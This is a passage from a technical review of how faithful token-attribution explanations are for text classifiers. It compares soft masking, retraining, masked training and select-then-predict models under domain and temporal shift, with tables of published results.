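The result for substitutes is harder to interpret. A language model that fills the gap in "a ___ plot" may insert "brilliant", which produces familiar text but adds evidence that the original did not contain. Accuracy can then fall because the inserted words are misleading, even if the texts look more natural than any of the others.

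The poor result for zero embeddings matters for the shift studies because all their normalized scores use a zeroed input to set the null difference. Suppose p(x) is 0.90 and the raw comprehensiveness is 0.35. If the model's probability for the zeroed input is 0.40, the normalized score is 0.70. If that probability is 0.60, the score is 1.17, which the formula caps at 1.

### Soft masking

Zhao and Aletras proposed to damage every token a little instead of removing some tokens completely. Their method first needs attribution scores aᵢ between 0 and 1. For each of the numbers in a token's embedding, the software then makes a random choice between keeping the number and setting it to zero:

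xᵢ′ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each entry of eᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise.

Soft sufficiency sets q = aᵢ, so important tokens stay mostly intact, while soft comprehensiveness sets q = 1 − aᵢ, so they lose the most. If "dull" has a score of 0.8, the sufficiency test keeps about 614 of its 768 numbers and the comprehensiveness test keeps about 154. The damaged text then replaces R or x∖R in the usual formulas.

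This has two advantages over hard removal. It doesn't require choosing a rationale length, and it accounts for the size of each score as well as its rank. Under hard removal, two methods that select the same ten tokens get the same result even if one assigns nearly all the importance to a single token.

To compare the tests, Zhao and Aletras paired each real attribution with a random one for the same text and counted how often each test scored the real one higher. The table shows the share of pairs where this happened, averaged over five attribution methods, four that use gradients and one that uses raw attention.

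| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, hard | Comprehensiveness, soft | Sufficiency, hard | Sufficiency, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.467 |
| AG News | 0.416 | 0.649 | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | 0.527 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

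Soft masking raised the share in six of the eight comparisons. But a coin toss would give 0.5, so even the soft versions hardly separated real attributions from random ones on average. Ties may explain part of this, because they count as failures and occur whenever neither removal lowers confidence, which gives both attributions a comprehensiveness of zero. The comparison also assumes that real methods are usually more faithful than random scores, which the planted-token tests give reason to doubt for gradient-times-input on BERT.

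The soft formulas have their own weakness because of how q is defined. If a method gives every token a score of 0.9, the sufficiency test keeps 90% of the text's embedding values and the comprehensiveness test destroys 90% of them, so the method probably does well on both even though it doesn't rank the tokens. One of Zhao and Aletras's examples fits this pattern. Integrated gradients gave the tokens in a news article very similar scores, and soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 and soft sufficiency 0.962, while the hard versions were 0.186 and 0.016. Zhao and Aletras interpret the example differently. They argue that if the model really did weigh all tokens about equally, a test that uses only the top few would be biased against a correct explanation.

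A random baseline made by shuffling a method's own scores among the tokens would show which interpretation is right. Shuffling keeps the total damage about the same and changes only where it falls, so a method with uniform scores would get a ratio of about 1.0.

Partly zeroed embeddings also differ from the embeddings of ordinary text. Zhao and Aletras compare their procedure to dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen numbers inside a network to zero, but dropout rates are not normally as high as 80% or 90%. Soft masking probably makes the artificial shift less abrupt without removing it.

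Other researchers now use the soft scores. *Noiser* (2025) adds the two soft scores together to judge explanations of large language models. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) reports both hard and soft scores, because earlier work found that faithfulness metrics often disagree.

### Removing tokens and retraining

Remove-and-retrain, the method that *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* introduced for images, makes damaged inputs familiar by training on them. It has four steps:

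1. Train a classifier and compute attribution scores for every training and test example.
2. Remove the highest-scoring share of features, such as 30%, from each example.
3. Train a new classifier on the damaged training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test data. Lower accuracy means a better attribution method.

The original experiments repeated training five times for each method and each share. A comparison of five methods at four shares would therefore take 100 training runs, plus an explanation for every training example. Zhao and colleagues left the test out of their study because of the computation it requires. Chrysostomou and Aletras left it out because they wanted to evaluate classifiers on other domains without retraining.

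Even if retraining took little compute, the test would not suit a deployed classifier, because it measures what a new model can learn from the remaining text. If the deployed classifier relied on "4/10", a faithful explanation leads to the removal of "4/10", and the new classifier learns to use "dull" instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful explanation gets a poor score.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identified a further error caused by the signs of the scores. Step 2 removes the tokens with the highest scores first, so tokens with negative scores remain. For example, it removes "terrific" from positive reviews, where the word supports the prediction, but leaves it in negative reviews, where it counts against the prediction. The new classifier can then learn that a remaining "terrific" marks a negative review.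 Madsen and colleagues had earlier made the more general objection that retraining leaks the correct label.

Cai and colleagues tested three gradient-based methods on three image datasets. Under remove-and-retrain, with 90% of the features removed, all three methods did worse than random removal. They then reversed the test by keeping only the top 10% of features, so that higher accuracy was better. In this version, integrated gradients ranked first on every dataset. To save time, they also proposed adjusting only the last layer of the original classifier, using 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining, and because the other layers stay fixed, the result reflects the original model more closely.

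They count the fact that integrated gradients scored best as support for the new test, since theory favours that method. This is weak support, because one purpose of such a test is to check whether the theory holds for real networks. The last-layer version also gave a surprising result on a transformer that classifies photographs. Cai and colleagues measured the area between the accuracy curve for keeping the top features and the curve for removing them, so higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 3.3 and gradient-times-input 2.1, while a version of integrated gradients with added noise scored 30.1. On an older type of network without attention, the three methods scored 21.5, 13.0 and 30.1, respectively.

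Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised 2026) showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a method's result can improve without any new information about the model. They blurred finished heat maps for images, which cannot add information about the classifier because blurring uses only the heat map. Yet one kind of blur improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. After retraining, a bird classifier was 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels had been removed, but 28% accurate when one random rectangle of the same size had been removed.

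Song and colleagues worked only with images, but shape might also matter for text. Removing six neighbouring words can take out a whole phrase, while removing six scattered words leaves most phrases readable. If a method tends to highlight neighbouring words, a fair comparison would remove random spans of similar length as well as random single tokens.

### Training the classifier to handle missing tokens

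Another remedy is to train the classifier on texts with missing tokens before deployment, so that the test measures the deployed model. For each text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.

Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points compared with ordinary training, and the method of removing tokens no longer made much difference. The largest remaining difference that Hase and colleagues report was 2.2 points, between the attention mask and zero embeddings with 80% of tokens removed.

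Masked training also changed the faithfulness scores. The table shows the average drop in confidence, in percentage points, when the rationale is removed. It compares integrated gradients with random search. Random search tries many random rationales for each text, using at most 1,000 runs of the model, and keeps the one with the best score.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients, ordinary training | Integrated gradients, masked training | Random search, ordinary training | Random search, masked training |
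|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.0 | 43.2 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | 16.8 | 12.2 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | 26.5 | 20.9 | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | 17.8 | 13.7 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | 15.5 | 11.8 | 35.3 | 22.2 |

Random search scored far higher than integrated gradients because it selects whatever changes the output. With ordinary training, part of its success came from fragments that happened to confuse the classifier. On SNLI, the search found short rationales on which the ordinary classifier was, on average, 1.5 points more confident than on the full text. With masked training, confidence on the best rationales the search found was 15.4 points lower than on the full text.

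For integrated gradients, masked training lowered comprehensiveness on four of the five datasets but improved sufficiency on all five. On MultiRC, for example, confidence on the rationale alone was 13.2 points below confidence on the full text after ordinary training and 4.7 points below after masked training. An organisation that switches to masked training can expect its scores to change for this reason, so scores from before and after the switch are not comparable.

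Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets, leaving half of the texts in each batch complete and masking tokens in the other half. They drew a separate masking rate for each masked text uniformly between 0% and 100%. They found no loss of accuracy on complete texts, although training took roughly twice as many rounds. Training the larger RoBERTa model was sometimes unstable on a few artificial reasoning tasks.

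They also tested whether masked texts had become in-distribution for the model. They recorded how the network's activations are usually distributed on validation data, then computed how unusual the activations were for each masked test text. Only the models with masked training passed consistently. Passing does not prove that masked texts are in-distribution, because the test can only fail to find a difference. As a simpler check, they masked every token. Ordinary classifiers then did worse than always picking the most common class, which shows that their response to empty input is close to arbitrary. Models with masked training did about as well as always picking that class.

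With such a model, Madsen and colleagues measured faithfulness by masking the highest-scoring tokens in steps, recomputing the scores after each step, and comparing the model's accuracy with its accuracy under random masking. Recomputing deals with redundancy, because once "4/10" has been masked, "dull" becomes important and gets a high score in the next round. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves as a percentage of what an ideal unsigned ranking would achieve. Zero means the ranking is no better than random. Rankings based on signed scores can exceed 100%, because masking tokens in that order can push the model towards the opposite label. For comparison, the table includes results from an earlier test that retrained the model after each step. bAbI-2 consists of questions about short artificial stories.

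| Scores | SST-2, masked training | SST-2, retraining | bAbI-2, masked training | bAbI-2, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Gradient-times-input, absolute | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Gradient-times-input, signed | −12.2 | not tested | 65.7 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | not tested | 136.3 | not tested |
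| Masking one token at a time, signed | 171.3 | not tested | 136.0 | not tested |

On film reviews, signed gradient-times-input did worse than random even though the model had been trained on inputs with missing tokens. Unfamiliar test inputs therefore don't fully explain the method's weakness on this kind of model, which agrees with the planted-token experiments. The weakness also depends on the task, since the method did much better than random on bAbI-2.

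Masking one token at a time, a form of occlusion, benefits most from masked training because the model has now been trained on the kind of input this method uses. The test also favours occlusion methods because it removes tokens in the same way as they do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the pretraining of a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its definition of faithfulness requires that the model has been trained on the kind of change that the test makes.

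Masked training has to happen before deployment, so it cannot be used to test whether the explanations of a classifier already in service are faithful. Fine-tuning that classifier on masked text would produce a different model. The test that Madsen and colleagues used also needs correct labels, which new data often lack. But sufficiency and comprehensiveness can be computed for a masked-trained model without labels.

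Masked training solves only part of the problem on newer text, because it teaches the model to handle missing words only in reviews from the training period. A 2026 review with half its words masked still contains new vocabulary in the other half. The familiarity check could help detect this. If complete reviews from a later period already fail it, they are unfamiliar to the model before the experimenter removes any tokens, and that may explain part of any change in the faithfulness score. Madsen and colleagues did not try the check on later text.

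## Faithfulness when the text comes from another domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected a classifier's explanations to become less faithful on text from another domain, just as its predictions become less accurate. They used six review datasets. SST (single sentences from film reviews, 17 tokens on average), IMDB (whole film reviews, 241 tokens) and Yelp (restaurant reviews, 154 tokens) have positive and negative labels. Three sets of Amazon reviews, covering digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments, also have a neutral label.

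They trained BERT-base on each collection, then tested it on that collection and, without retraining, on the two others with the same labels, which gives twelve transfers. On every test set they applied the normalized removal tests to raw attention, the attention-weighted gradient, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and random scores. The Yelp classifier was trained on 476,000 reviews and the SST classifier on 6,920 sentences, so a single transfer mixes the effects of topic, text length and amount of training data.

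### Higher scores without better explanations

Many raw scores rose out of domain. When the Yelp classifier moved to SST, the sufficiency of the attention-weighted gradient rose from 0.32 to 0.45, but that of random tokens rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so the ratio between them fell from 1.39 to 1.10. Gradient-times-input scored 0.41 on SST, the same as random tokens. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend relying on a method in a new domain only if it beats random tokens there.

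The table shows sufficiency for this transfer and several others, with the comprehensiveness ratio in the last column. The ratios come from published averages rounded to two decimals, so they can be off by up to about 0.1.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random tokens | Attention-weighted gradient | Ratio | Gradient-times-input | Ratio | Attention-weighted gradient, comprehensiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
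| Yelp | Yelp | 0.23 | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 1.67 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Yelp | *IMDB* | 0.18 | 0.34 | 1.89 | 0.22 | 1.22 | 1.79 |
| *IMDB* | *IMDB* | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.72 | 0.36 | 1.13 | 3.00 |
| *IMDB* | Yelp | 0.35 | 0.48 | 1.37 | 0.36 | 1.03 | 2.14 |
| Pantry | Pantry | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.84 | 0.28 | 1.12 | 2.10 |
| Pantry | Instruments | 0.17 | 0.42 | 2.47 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
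| Instruments | Instruments | 0.16 | 0.34 | 2.13 | 0.18 | 1.13 | 2.00 |
| Instruments | Pantry | 0.22 | 0.39 | 1.77 | 0.24 | 1.09 | 1.89 |

Raw scores can also mislead in the other direction. When the pantry classifier moved to instrument reviews, the attention-weighted gradient's sufficiency fell from 0.46 to 0.42, but its ratio to the sufficiency of random tokens rose from 1.84 to 2.47 because the random tokens' score fell much more.

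The attention-weighted gradient beat random tokens on both tests in all twelve transfers. Its sufficiency ratio averaged 1.68 on the training domains and 1.73 on the new ones, while its average comprehensiveness ratio fell from 2.21 to 2.05. Changing domain therefore did little harm on average, although the ratios clearly rose or fell in individual transfers.

Gradient-times-input scored low even on the training domains, where its average sufficiency ratio was 1.11, compared with 1.10 on the new ones. Its comprehensiveness ratio fell in ten of the twelve transfers, but never by much more than 0.2. Integrated gradients stayed within 0.02 of gradient-times-input on every raw score, which fits the earlier suggestion that BERT's first LayerNorm makes the two methods nearly equivalent. Raw attention and DeepLIFT sometimes did worse than chance. For the instrument classifier on pantry reviews,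 their comprehensiveness was 0.22 and 0.25, compared with 0.27 for random tokens.

A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to these changes. The *IMDB* classifier had an F1 of 91.1 on film reviews and 91.0 on Yelp, yet both ratios of the attention-weighted gradient fell considerably. The pantry classifier's F1 dropped from 70.2 to 64.5 on instrument reviews, while both ratios rose. A developer who monitored only F1 would have worried about the instrument reviews and not about Yelp. F1 scores on different test sets are not strictly comparable, however, since a classifier trained on Yelp reaches 96.9 there.

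The averages over rationale lengths also don't show a failure at the shortest length. For the Yelp classifier on SST, the top 2% of tokens by attention-weighted gradient scored about the same as random tokens, with a sufficiency of 0.46 against 0.47 and a comprehensiveness of 0.09 against 0.08. At 20%, the attention-weighted gradient scored higher than random on both sufficiency (0.55 against 0.49) and comprehensiveness (0.35 against 0.20).

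Chrysostomou and Aletras probably calculated their averages by dividing the sum of the scores at four lengths by five instead of four. This would lower every raw average by a fifth but leave the ratios unchanged. On *IMDB*, the attention-weighted gradient's sufficiency was 0.42, 0.64 and 0.75 at the three shortest lengths. For the four lengths to average the reported 0.55, the score for half the tokens would have to drop to 0.39, which is implausible.

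Explanation methods that are trained on old data may behave differently. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a test of an explainer that had learned to break a two-layer network's activations into components. As the inputs moved further from the training data, this fixed explainer became steadily less faithful. Gradient methods have no such learned part, and their results across the twelve transfers show no steady decline.

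### Models that select before they predict

Removal tests are hard to interpret. An alternative is to use a select-then-predict model, which first chooses some tokens as its rationale and then classifies the text from those tokens alone.

Jain and colleagues proposed a simple way to build one, called FRESH:

1. Train a classifier on full texts and compute attribution scores for its predictions.
2. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring tokens or the unbroken span with the highest total score.
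3. Train a second classifier on the extracted tokens only, and use it for predictions.

They call the result faithful by construction, because the second classifier is never given the rest of the text. This holds even if the scores in step 1 were unfaithful to the original classifier. On film reviews of about 700 words, a second classifier given 30% of each review reached an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the full text. On SST, it reached 0.81 with 20% of each sentence, compared with 0.90 for the full sentence.

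FRESH guarantees only that the second classifier uses no text outside the rationale. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it can't readily explain why it selected a particular rationale, or how the second classifier uses it. Since the selection step has access to the whole review, the choice of tokens can itself carry information. If it tended to keep full stops from negative reviews and commas from positive ones, the second classifier could learn to predict the label from punctuation. A reader would then learn nothing about the review from the rationale, even though it was exactly what the classifier used.

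HardKuma trains selection and prediction together. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, wanted to avoid a problem with yes-or-no choices, which have no useful gradient and therefore make joint training unstable. In their design, a selector network gives each token two positive numbers, a and b, that set the shape of a probability distribution. The model then draws a gate h for the token and multiplies its embedding by h:

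k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), with u uniform between 0 and 1

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

h = min(1, max(0, t)).

The second line stretches the range from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1), and the third clips the result to [0, 1]. A gate can be exactly 0, which removes the token, or exactly 1, which keeps it whole. Values in between let gradients reach the selector. With a = b = 0.5, the gate is 0 in about 16% of draws and 1 in about 21%. Training automatically adjusts a penalty on the expected share of open gates to steer the model towards a chosen rationale length. At test time, the model uses the most likely of the three outcomes (0, 1 or in between) instead of a random draw.

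Chrysostomou and Aletras tested both designs on the same transfers, with BERT for FRESH and an LSTM for HardKuma. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five training runs. FRESH uses the highest-scoring tokens, between 2% and 20% of the text depending on the dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, full text | FRESH, attention-weighted gradient | FRESH, gradient-times-input | LSTM, full text | HardKuma |
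|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Yelp | 87.9 | 88.1 | 59.6 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| *IMDB* | Yelp | 91.0 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 41.0 | 47.2 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.9 | 94.0 | 70.5 | 96.0 | 92.4 |
| Yelp | SST | 86.8 | 59.3 | 67.7 | 80.4 | 72.4 |
| Yelp | *IMDB* | 88.6 | 78.0 | 53.0 | 84.5 | 73.3 |
| Pantry | Instruments | 64.5 | 63.8 | 40.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| Instruments | Pantry | 68.2 | 64.5 | 44.6 | 61.1 | 59.5 |

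Chrysostomou and Aletras are too generous in concluding that HardKuma can be used out of domain without much loss. It was not significantly different from the full-text LSTM in nine of the twelve transfers, but that doesn't always mean it did well. From SST to *IMDB*, HardKuma's F1 was 6.2 points lower, but its standard deviation of 15.1 over five runs would have made almost any difference non-significant. From *IMDB* to Yelp, the two models were comparable because both failed, scoring below what random guessing would give on two equally common labels.

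FRESH with the attention-weighted gradient or DeepLIFT performed nearly as well as full-text BERT in five transfers. Its worst result was again from Yelp to SST, where F1 fell to 59.3. Rationale length may be part of the reason, since the second classifier had learned from about 15 tokens per Yelp review but received only about three per SST sentence. Rationales were also much shorter than in training in the other transfer with a large loss, from Yelp to IMDB.

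The same classifier was badly overconfident on SST. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 33.5 percentage points, up from 4.3 on Yelp. Full-text BERT's error on SST was 8.5 points. A user would have seen a rationale that was faithful by construction alongside a confident prediction that was often wrong.

FRESH's F1 also depends on whether the rationale is one unbroken span or scattered tokens. On Yelp's own test set, using a single span raised F1 from 70.5 to 81.8 with gradient-times-input but lowered it from 94.0 to 91.8 with the attention-weighted gradient.

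### Removal scores do not predict FRESH's accuracy

Chrysostomou and Aletras hoped that sufficiency and comprehensiveness would predict which attribution method works best in FRESH. For each pair of training and test sets, they ranked the methods by removal score and by FRESH's F1, then correlated the two rankings. For sufficiency, the correlation ranged from 0.97, when training and testing on SST, to −0.67, when training on Yelp and testing on SST. Only four correlations were statistically significant. With five methods in each ranking, a correlation has to reach about 0.9 to be significant, so most of these results are inconclusive rather than evidence of no relation. Several F1 scores for integrated gradients also have exactly the same value and standard deviation as another method's, which looks like a copying error.

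Sufficiency and FRESH disagree most clearly on DeepLIFT. On pantry reviews, DeepLIFT's sufficiency was 0.19, below the 0.25 of random tokens, but FRESH reached an F1 of 67.2 with DeepLIFT's rationales, close to the 70.2 for the full text. Both results can be right, because sufficiency depends on the original classifier's output for a fragment, while FRESH trains a new classifier on such fragments.

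In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found a similar gap for human-annotated rationales. Across four language models and a range of classification tasks, training a classifier to attend to rationales was no more likely to improve it when those rationales had good sufficiency. They argue that sufficiency largely measures how much the surrounding words affect the prediction. In one film review, the classifier was more confident in the correct label from "the greatest family-oriented" alone than from the whole sentence.

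### Does low agreement mean fewer spurious cues?

Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared explanations from different classifiers for the same text. For an SST sentence, for example, they correlated the token ranking from the SST classifier with the ranking from the Yelp classifier. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients gave strongly correlated rankings but did worst in FRESH out of domain, while the attention-weighted gradient and DeepLIFT had low correlations and did best. They had expected methods with similar rankings across classifiers to do best. They concluded that low correlation indicates less attachment to spurious cues, meaning words that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

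The evidence does not support this conclusion. Random scores had almost no correlation between classifiers, so low correlation alone doesn't indicate quality. The comparison also mixes differences between methods with differences between domains. Gradient-times-input did worst in FRESH on the training domains too, and Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest in an appendix that this general weakness explains its poor performance. Its high correlations may come from the embeddings, which all the classifiers inherited from the same pretrained BERT.

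Looking at one method at a time avoids this problem. For the attention-weighted gradient, the table compares the two foreign classifiers on each test set. Agreement is the share of a foreign classifier's top 20% of tokens that are also in the top 20% for the classifier trained on that domain. Loss is full-text BERT's F1 minus FRESH's F1.

| Tested on | Classifier with higher agreement | Agreement | Loss | Classifier with lower agreement | Agreement | Loss |
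|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | *IMDB* | 0.42 | 4.9 | Yelp | 0.31 | 27.5 |
| *IMDB* | SST | 0.39 | 2.5 | Yelp | 0.32 | 10.6 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.29 | −0.2 | *IMDB* | 0.27 | 3.2 |
| Music | Pantry | 0.44 | 1.8 | Instruments | 0.37 | 1.3 |
| Pantry | Instruments | 0.54 | 3.7 | Music | 0.40 | 5.5 |
| Instruments | Pantry | 0.51 | 0.7 | Music | 0.33 | 3.2 |

In five of the six pairs, the classifier with higher agreement lost less. This pattern is evidence against the spurious-cue interpretation, though six pairs is a small sample and rationale length could explain the two large losses.

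The highlighted words also change with the classifier's training domain. In the film review "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the attention-weighted gradient highlighted "funny" for both film classifiers but mostly "behavior" for the Yelp classifier. Chrysostomou and Aletras consider "behavior" more typical of restaurant reviews. Agreement was low in this example because the Yelp classifier relied on a word typical of its training domain.

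Newer work finds no simple relation either. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) correlated the difference in average integrated-gradients scores between domains with the loss of F1 over twelve transfers. The correlation was 0.21 with a separate classifier for each domain, 0.007 with one classifier on both domains, and 0.04 when they counted only words that occur in both. They point out that shared words are mostly general ones such as "great" and "terrible", whose scores hardly change, so this last comparison excludes the domain-specific words most likely to cause trouble. Twelve transfers are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

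Planting a known cue, as Bastings and colleagues did, is a better way to test whether a method reveals a model's reliance on that cue. But a method that passes this test may still not help someone who doesn't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) distinguishes these two cases and finds that explanations are largely ineffective when the cue is unknown.

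### Training a classifier for more faithful explanations

The methods so far take the classifier as it is. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement and Explanation Guided Training*, changed the classifier instead. Their procedure, REGEX, adds three penalties to ordinary training:

- a penalty on large gradients of the loss with respect to the embeddings;
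- a penalty on how much the output changes under the most harmful small change to the embeddings, which the software searches for at each step;
- a penalty on differences between the model's attention and its integrated-gradients scores, both for the original text and for a copy with the lowest-scoring 15% of tokens masked.

Training with REGEX takes 2.1 times as long as ordinary training, but prediction takes no longer. Li and colleagues used the same six datasets and twelve transfers. The table shows results for the attention-weighted gradient, with ordinary training before the arrow and REGEX after it.

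| Trained on | Tested on | Sufficiency | Sufficiency of random tokens | Sufficiency ratio | Comprehensiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | SST | 0.45 → 0.76 | 0.41 → 0.33 | 1.10 → 2.30 | 1.41 → 3.56 |
| *IMDB* | Yelp | 0.48 → 0.81 | 0.35 → 0.32 | 1.37 → 2.53 | 2.14 → 3.55 |
| Pantry | Instruments | 0.42 → 0.81 | 0.17 → 0.55 | 2.47 → 1.47 | 2.17 → 4.29 |
| Instruments | Pantry | 0.39 → 0.81 | 0.22 → 0.56 | 1.77 → 1.45 | 1.89 → 3.85 |

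The improvement is large on both tests from Yelp to SST, where ordinary training gave the poorest explanations. On Amazon reviews, raw sufficiency doubled but the ratio fell, because random tokens became sufficient too. Part of that fall is due to the ratio's ceiling, which is only 1.8 when random tokens score 0.56. For the instrument classifier on pantry reviews, the attention-weighted gradient's score was 22% of the way from the random score to a perfect score before REGEX and 57% after.

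Not every method improved, although the paper's abstract reports better faithfulness "in all settings". For the instrument classifier, the comprehensiveness of gradient-times-input fell on all three test sets, for example from 0.27 to 0.16 on pantry reviews. The comparison with ordinary training is also flawed. The baseline figures are identical to those of Chrysostomou and Aletras, who used four rationale lengths starting at 2%, whereas Li and colleagues describe five starting at 1%. This mismatch may account for some of the difference in raw scores, which is another reason to prefer ratios.

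Most of the gain on SST came from the first two penalties. Without them, the attention-weighted gradient's sufficiency fell from 0.68 to 0.54 and its comprehensiveness from 0.56 to 0.33. Without the attention penalty, the scores fell only to 0.66 and 0.54. Li and colleagues did not repeat this analysis on text from other domains.

Removal scores can also rise without any change in the explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised a model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness without changing its predictions or explanations for ordinary test texts. They exploited a model's ability to recognise rationales, and texts with the rationale removed, and to treat them differently from complete texts. REGEX also trains on partly masked texts and changes how the classifier responds to altered input, although it was not designed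 to raise scores in this way. Some of its gain may therefore come from the classifier's changed behaviour on fragments.

FRESH provides a partial check because its second classifier learns directly from the rationales. From Yelp to SST, F1 rose from 59.3 to 82.0 with REGEX when the rationales came from the attention-weighted gradient. With raw attention, F1 fell from 69.8 to 58.1, and with gradient-times-input it barely changed, from 67.7 to 67.6.

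## Faithfulness when the text is newer than the training data

Moving a restaurant-review classifier to film reviews changes the subject all at once, whereas new words and topics appear gradually if it stays on restaurant reviews. Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested whether token scores stay faithful under this gradual change. They trained BERT classifiers on older texts, then compared eight attribution methods on texts from the same years and from later ones. Their study was the first to examine this question at length, and it is still the main evidence on text.

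### Six datasets split by date

Zhao and colleagues divided each dataset into a training period and two later periods. They held back part of the training period as a same-period test set and used each later period as a later-period test set. Each classifier stayed the same across its three test sets, so any difference in its scores comes from the texts.

The last column of the table gives the number of years between the median date of the training texts and the median date of each later test set.

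| Dataset | Task | Training period | First later test set | Second later test set | Median gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | topic of a news article | Aug 2004 – Dec 2006 | Jan – Dec 2007 | Jan – Feb 2008 | 2.4 and 3.0 |
| X-FACT | truthfulness of a short statement | Apr 1995 – Aug 2016 | Aug 2016 – Sep 2017 | Sep 2017 – Nov 2018 | 4.5 and 5.7 |
| FactCheck | misinformation or truthful story | Sep 1995 – May 2019 | May 2019 – May 2020 | May 2020 – Jul 2021 | 3.6 and 4.5 |
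| Amazon music | sentiment, three classes | Aug 1998 – May 2016 | May – Dec 2016 | Dec 2016 – Sep 2018 | 1.9 and 2.9 |
| Amazon pantry | sentiment, three classes | Apr 2006 – Jul 2017 | Jul 2017 – Jan 2018 | Jan – Oct 2018 | 1.3 and 1.8 |
| Yelp | sentiment, five classes | Feb 2005 – Dec 2018 | Jan 2019 – Dec 2020 | Jan 2021 – Jan 2022 | 8.0 and 10.0 |

For the Amazon and fact-checking datasets, Zhao and colleagues drew the training and same-period data from the oldest 80% of texts and each later test set from a further 10%. For AG News and Yelp, they drew the same number of texts from each calendar year. The training sets ranged from 7,232 statements in X-FACT to 101,774 music reviews. The researchers trained each BERT-base classifier with five random seeds.

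The eight methods were raw attention, the attention-weighted gradient, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, LIME and DeepLiftSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines. Each method was scored by the ratios of its normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness to those of a random baseline.

They expected faithfulness to fall wherever F1 fell, because a well-calibrated classifier that is right less often is also less confident, and both tests measure changes in confidence. This reasoning applies better to raw scores than to the ratios they used, since normalizing and dividing by the random score remove much of the effect of an overall drop in confidence.

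### Ratios and F1 by period

Each table cell gives the same-period result, then the two later results in date order. A ratio of 1.0 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | F1 | Attention-weighted gradient, sufficiency | Attention-weighted gradient, comprehensiveness | Gradient-times-input, sufficiency | Gradient-times-input, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.1, 87.5, 85.5 | 1.51, 1.48, 1.49 | 2.95, 2.96, 3.08 | 1.32, 1.29, 1.26 | 2.00, 2.00, 2.04 |
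| X-FACT | 38.2, 37.4, 38.2 | 1.16, 1.15, 1.14 | 1.64, 1.74, 1.58 | 1.02, 1.03, 1.02 | 1.22, 1.26, 1.15 |
| FactCheck | 71.1, 70.6, 73.5 | 2.80, 1.15, 1.26 | 2.85, 0.99, 1.06 | 1.41, 0.96, 1.22 | 1.95, 1.10, 1.00 |
| Amazon music | 69.3, 63.7, 58.2 | 1.31, 1.19, 1.16 | 2.71, 2.63, 2.52 | 0.83, 0.84, 0.84 | 1.76, 1.82, 1.73 |
| Amazon pantry | 69.6, 68.2, 68.1 | 2.18, 2.14, 2.06 | 2.14, 2.13, 2.12 | 1.47, 1.51, 1.52 | 1.62, 1.62, 1.64 |
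| Yelp | 60.3, 59.2, 61.0 | 2.16, 2.39, 2.39 | 2.52, 2.30, 2.27 | 1.38, 1.58, 1.60 | 1.65, 1.67, 1.63 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attention-weighted gradient is the most robust method. It had the highest ratio of the eight methods in 21 of the 24 later-period comparisons, and all three exceptions are on FactCheck. On the other five datasets, its average sufficiency ratio went from 1.66 in the training period to 1.65 in the latest period, and its average comprehensiveness ratio from 2.39 to 2.31.

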